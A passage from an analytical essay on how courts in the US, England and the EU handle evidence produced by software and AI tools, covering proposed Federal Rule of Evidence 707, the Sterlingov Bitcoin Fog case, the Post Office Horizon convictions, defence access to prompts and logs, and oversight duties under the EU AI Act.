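A method can be admitted without a known error rate. The official note to the 2023 amendment advises judges to obtain an estimate "where possible", according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test*. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire has read the note to mean that an error rate is preferable but may not always be available. Federal appeals courts have applied the same four factors to software that interprets mixed DNA samples, according to Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand*.

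An examiner who searched a phone with established software can explain her method, and another examiner can repeat it. If she relied on a natural-language interface's answer instead, the judge needs to know the underlying tool's error rate and also how often the interface writes the wrong query or leaves something out of its answer.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but not a witness who types a question and reads out the answer. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, gives the extreme example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. He writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony.

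Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the proposal after a public consultation. Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The party would also have to notify the other side.

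The draft's explanatory note uses the example of a technician "who enters a question and prints out the answer". It tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether the other side has access to the system. These are sensible questions about a phone-evidence interface. But the rule would cover only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A court might treat "A did not contact B" as a plain statement of fact and decide the rule didn't apply.

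Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The advisory committee recommended no action in May 2026. The committee above it agreed in June and sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes that the advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

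Critics of the rule argue that it addresses a problem that hasn't arisen. One witness told the committee that a search of case law in January 2026 had found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts (2026)). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence this way, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be true, because a search of case law finds only disputes that a court wrote about, and there may be no written decision if a defence lawyer doesn't object to an officer's summary of a phone's contents.

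Some critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace experts with AI. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right that rejecting the rule doesn't keep such evidence out.

Bellin would instead extend the ban on hearsay to statements by AI. The ban generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and its existing exceptions would help judges decide which AI statements to admit. The advisory committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine software. But a party could call the examiner who ran the search as a witness, and the hearsay approach would give parties a reason to do so.

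### Blockchain tracing in *United States v. Sterlingov*

Roman Sterlingov's trial in Washington, DC, shows that a court can admit a tool's results even when the tool has no settled error rate. Prosecutors accused him of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin to hide where it came from. Their experts linked payments to the service using Reactor, a Chainalysis program that groups addresses likely to have the same owner.

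The defence called Reactor "junk science" and argued that it had not been peer reviewed and had no known error rate, according to Conventus Law's *The Bitcoin Fog Case*. Its expert, Jonelle Still, worked for CipherTrace, a rival tracing company owned by Mastercard. In a 41-page report, she called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees tracing companies (Fortune (2024)). The defence also wanted its expert to examine Reactor's source code. Chainalysis (2023) responded by proposing a court order to restrict how that expert could use it.

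Mastercard then withdrew Still's testimony because the CipherTrace data she had relied on was itself "unverifiable and unauditable". The defence argued that this proved its point about the whole industry.

Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024. He found that information from legal orders, leaked data and other tracing tools supported Reactor's results. He also noted that the software grouped addresses conservatively and that nobody had identified a false positive despite extensive use. An analyst could check particular groups by hand against the public blockchain, but this would take hours. A jury convicted Sterlingov on 12 March 2024, according to Stout, a consulting firm.

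The lack of known false positives is the weakest of these reasons. A wrong link may be discovered only if somebody investigates it, and a person police wrongly suspect may never learn that software was responsible. The independent evidence supporting Reactor's results is a much stronger reason, because a faulty grouping rule would probably have produced results that conflicted with some of that evidence.

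A prosecutor using *Sterlingov* to defend an interface's answer about a phone would need similar support. Reactor applies defined rules to public records, whereas a language model may write a different query each time, and the phone's contents are private. An examiner could confirm the answer by searching the extraction separately, but then the prosecutor may as well present the examiner's result.

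### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, which Fujitsu built for the Post Office, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. Faults in the software made it report shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran its branches responsible for these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them itself, using Horizon's figures as key evidence. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting after signing accounts they couldn't explain.

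Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, according to Mayer Brown (2025). That is about 53 a year, compared with eight a year over the previous 11 years. This increase should have led prosecutors to ask whether subpostmasters had become less honest or the new system was wrong. Courts overturned some convictions individually, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest on 24 May 2024.

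English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had worked properly or that any fault hadn't affected the output. In 1995, the Post Office told the Law Commission, which was reviewing the rule, that prosecuting would be difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate (GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*). Two years later, the commission recommended repealing the section, and Parliament repealed it.

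Courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) traces this presumption to the Law Commission's wording about "mechanical instruments", which the Commission meant to include computers. EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it worked. But subpostmasters couldn't inspect Horizon, and the Post Office didn't disclose what it knew about the faults.

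The presumption placed the first burden on the people least able to meet it, but it wasn't the only cause of the wrongful convictions. The failure to disclose would have been just as serious under the old rule, and a witness who testified that the computer seemed to be working might have satisfied section 69. The presumption is also a poor fit for language models, because a model can be working properly and still write a false sentence.

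In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* called for evidence on the presumption. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not data that a device merely records. Such a reform would cover the interface's answer but not the messages on A's phone. The Danish phone records would be harder to classify, because they began as recorded data but lost rows when software converted them.

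PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed requiring prosecutors and software developers to prove that a system is reliable. The main argument against this is that it would cause delays. Ministers warned in 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed in February 2026 to bring back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a reproduction of the official record, shows that she withdrew the amendment and proposed a milder one in March. The March amendment would have abolished the presumption but kept computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the objection about delay, since most computer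 evidence goes unchallenged.

Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter in which the minister said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must pass formal tests. He observed that criminal courts in both countries were still functioning (Parallel Parliament). After a meeting with the minister, he believed that she would act through the rules of criminal procedure instead of legislation. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too.

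That change doesn't appear to have happened, and the presumption seems to remain in force nearly two years after the call for evidence. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the parts on expert evidence or hearsay.

### What the defence needs

In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that made it (Parallel Parliament). For an answer about a phone, the defence needs five things:

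| Material | What it could reveal in the robbery case |
|---|---|
| The question as the prosecutor typed it | She asked about "contact" without defining it |
| The query or function calls | The software searched for only one of B's numbers and ignored calls |
| The model, its settings and the software version | The vendor has since replaced the model or corrected a fault |
| Logs of all related questions, results and answers | The search found the calendar entry about the move, but the answer left it out |
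| The original phone data | "Outside now", or messages in an app that the tool couldn't decode |

The original data matters most, because a defence examiner can search it without the prosecution's software. A lawyer who can't afford an examiner will find the logs most useful, since she can see from a description of the query that it left out calls.

The prompt behind an AI tool's output is easy to lose. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York estate case, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculations but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot a similar question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. Williams cites a judge's improvised experiments as a sign that courts lack proper evidence about these tools. The judge in *Weber* also ruled that lawyers should disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the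 court can hold a hearing on its reliability.

Under the US Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16, the defence can ask for data that is material to its case, the results of forensic tests, and the basis for an expert's opinions. If an examiner testifies about an answer, the defence has a strong claim to her question and query. But the rule generally protects internal documents that prosecutors make while preparing a case. A prosecutor who questions the phone herself could therefore argue that her prompts are protected, which can make her search harder for the defence to examine than one run by an examiner.

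The constitutional duty to disclose important favourable evidence can still apply. If the software answered "no contact" on Monday and "four contacts" on Tuesday, the conflict may help the defence attack the software's reliability. PROBabLE Futures argues that prosecutors should treat such tools' errors as important exculpatory evidence. But the defence can use the Monday answer only if it knows the answer existed and the prosecutor's office kept it. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing evidence that might have helped the defence violates the Constitution only if the police acted in bad faith. Automatically deleting an interface's history after 30 days would probably not count as bad faith.

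In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or assist the defence, and police must keep relevant material. A prompt or log can fall within these duties, but they don't specifically require police to save one. In its July 2026 response on disclosure, quoted by Beyond the Vote (2026), the government promises that AI use will be lawful, fair, proportionate and transparent, but this doesn't settle whether police must save prompts or logs. Software can also cause disclosure failures. According to Lexis+, the Serious Fraud Office is reviewing past cases because of problems with its own software and has so far found nothing that casts doubt on a conviction.

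California has a more specific rule for police reports, Senate Bill 524, which was signed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A report that an officer wrote partly or entirely with AI must disclose this and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the software and any video or audio it drew on.

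A defence lawyer can therefore compare the draft with the signed report and see what the officer changed. The law wouldn't help her much with a prosecutor's search of A's phone, because it covers police reports and doesn't require the record to include the prompt or a database query.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how AI systems are designed and used, but not which evidence courts can admit. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions, and helping judges research and interpret facts and law. The rules for police use also apply to prosecutors.

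A function that looks for contradictions between a suspect's statement and the data on his phone would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. A simple message search might not, because the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision. This exemption fits these interfaces poorly, because a search that wrongly finds nothing can strongly influence a decision.

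Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. Organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Naming automation bias in law is useful, but the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggested that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Article 14 is more concrete about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police as disproportionate.

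High-risk systems must also log their operation automatically, and organisations using them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A murder trial may begin long after that, so a prosecutor's office needs to keep them longer.

EU legislators agreed to postpone the duties for law enforcement and justice from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European prosecutor's office that wants these protections will have to write them into its contracts and its own rules.
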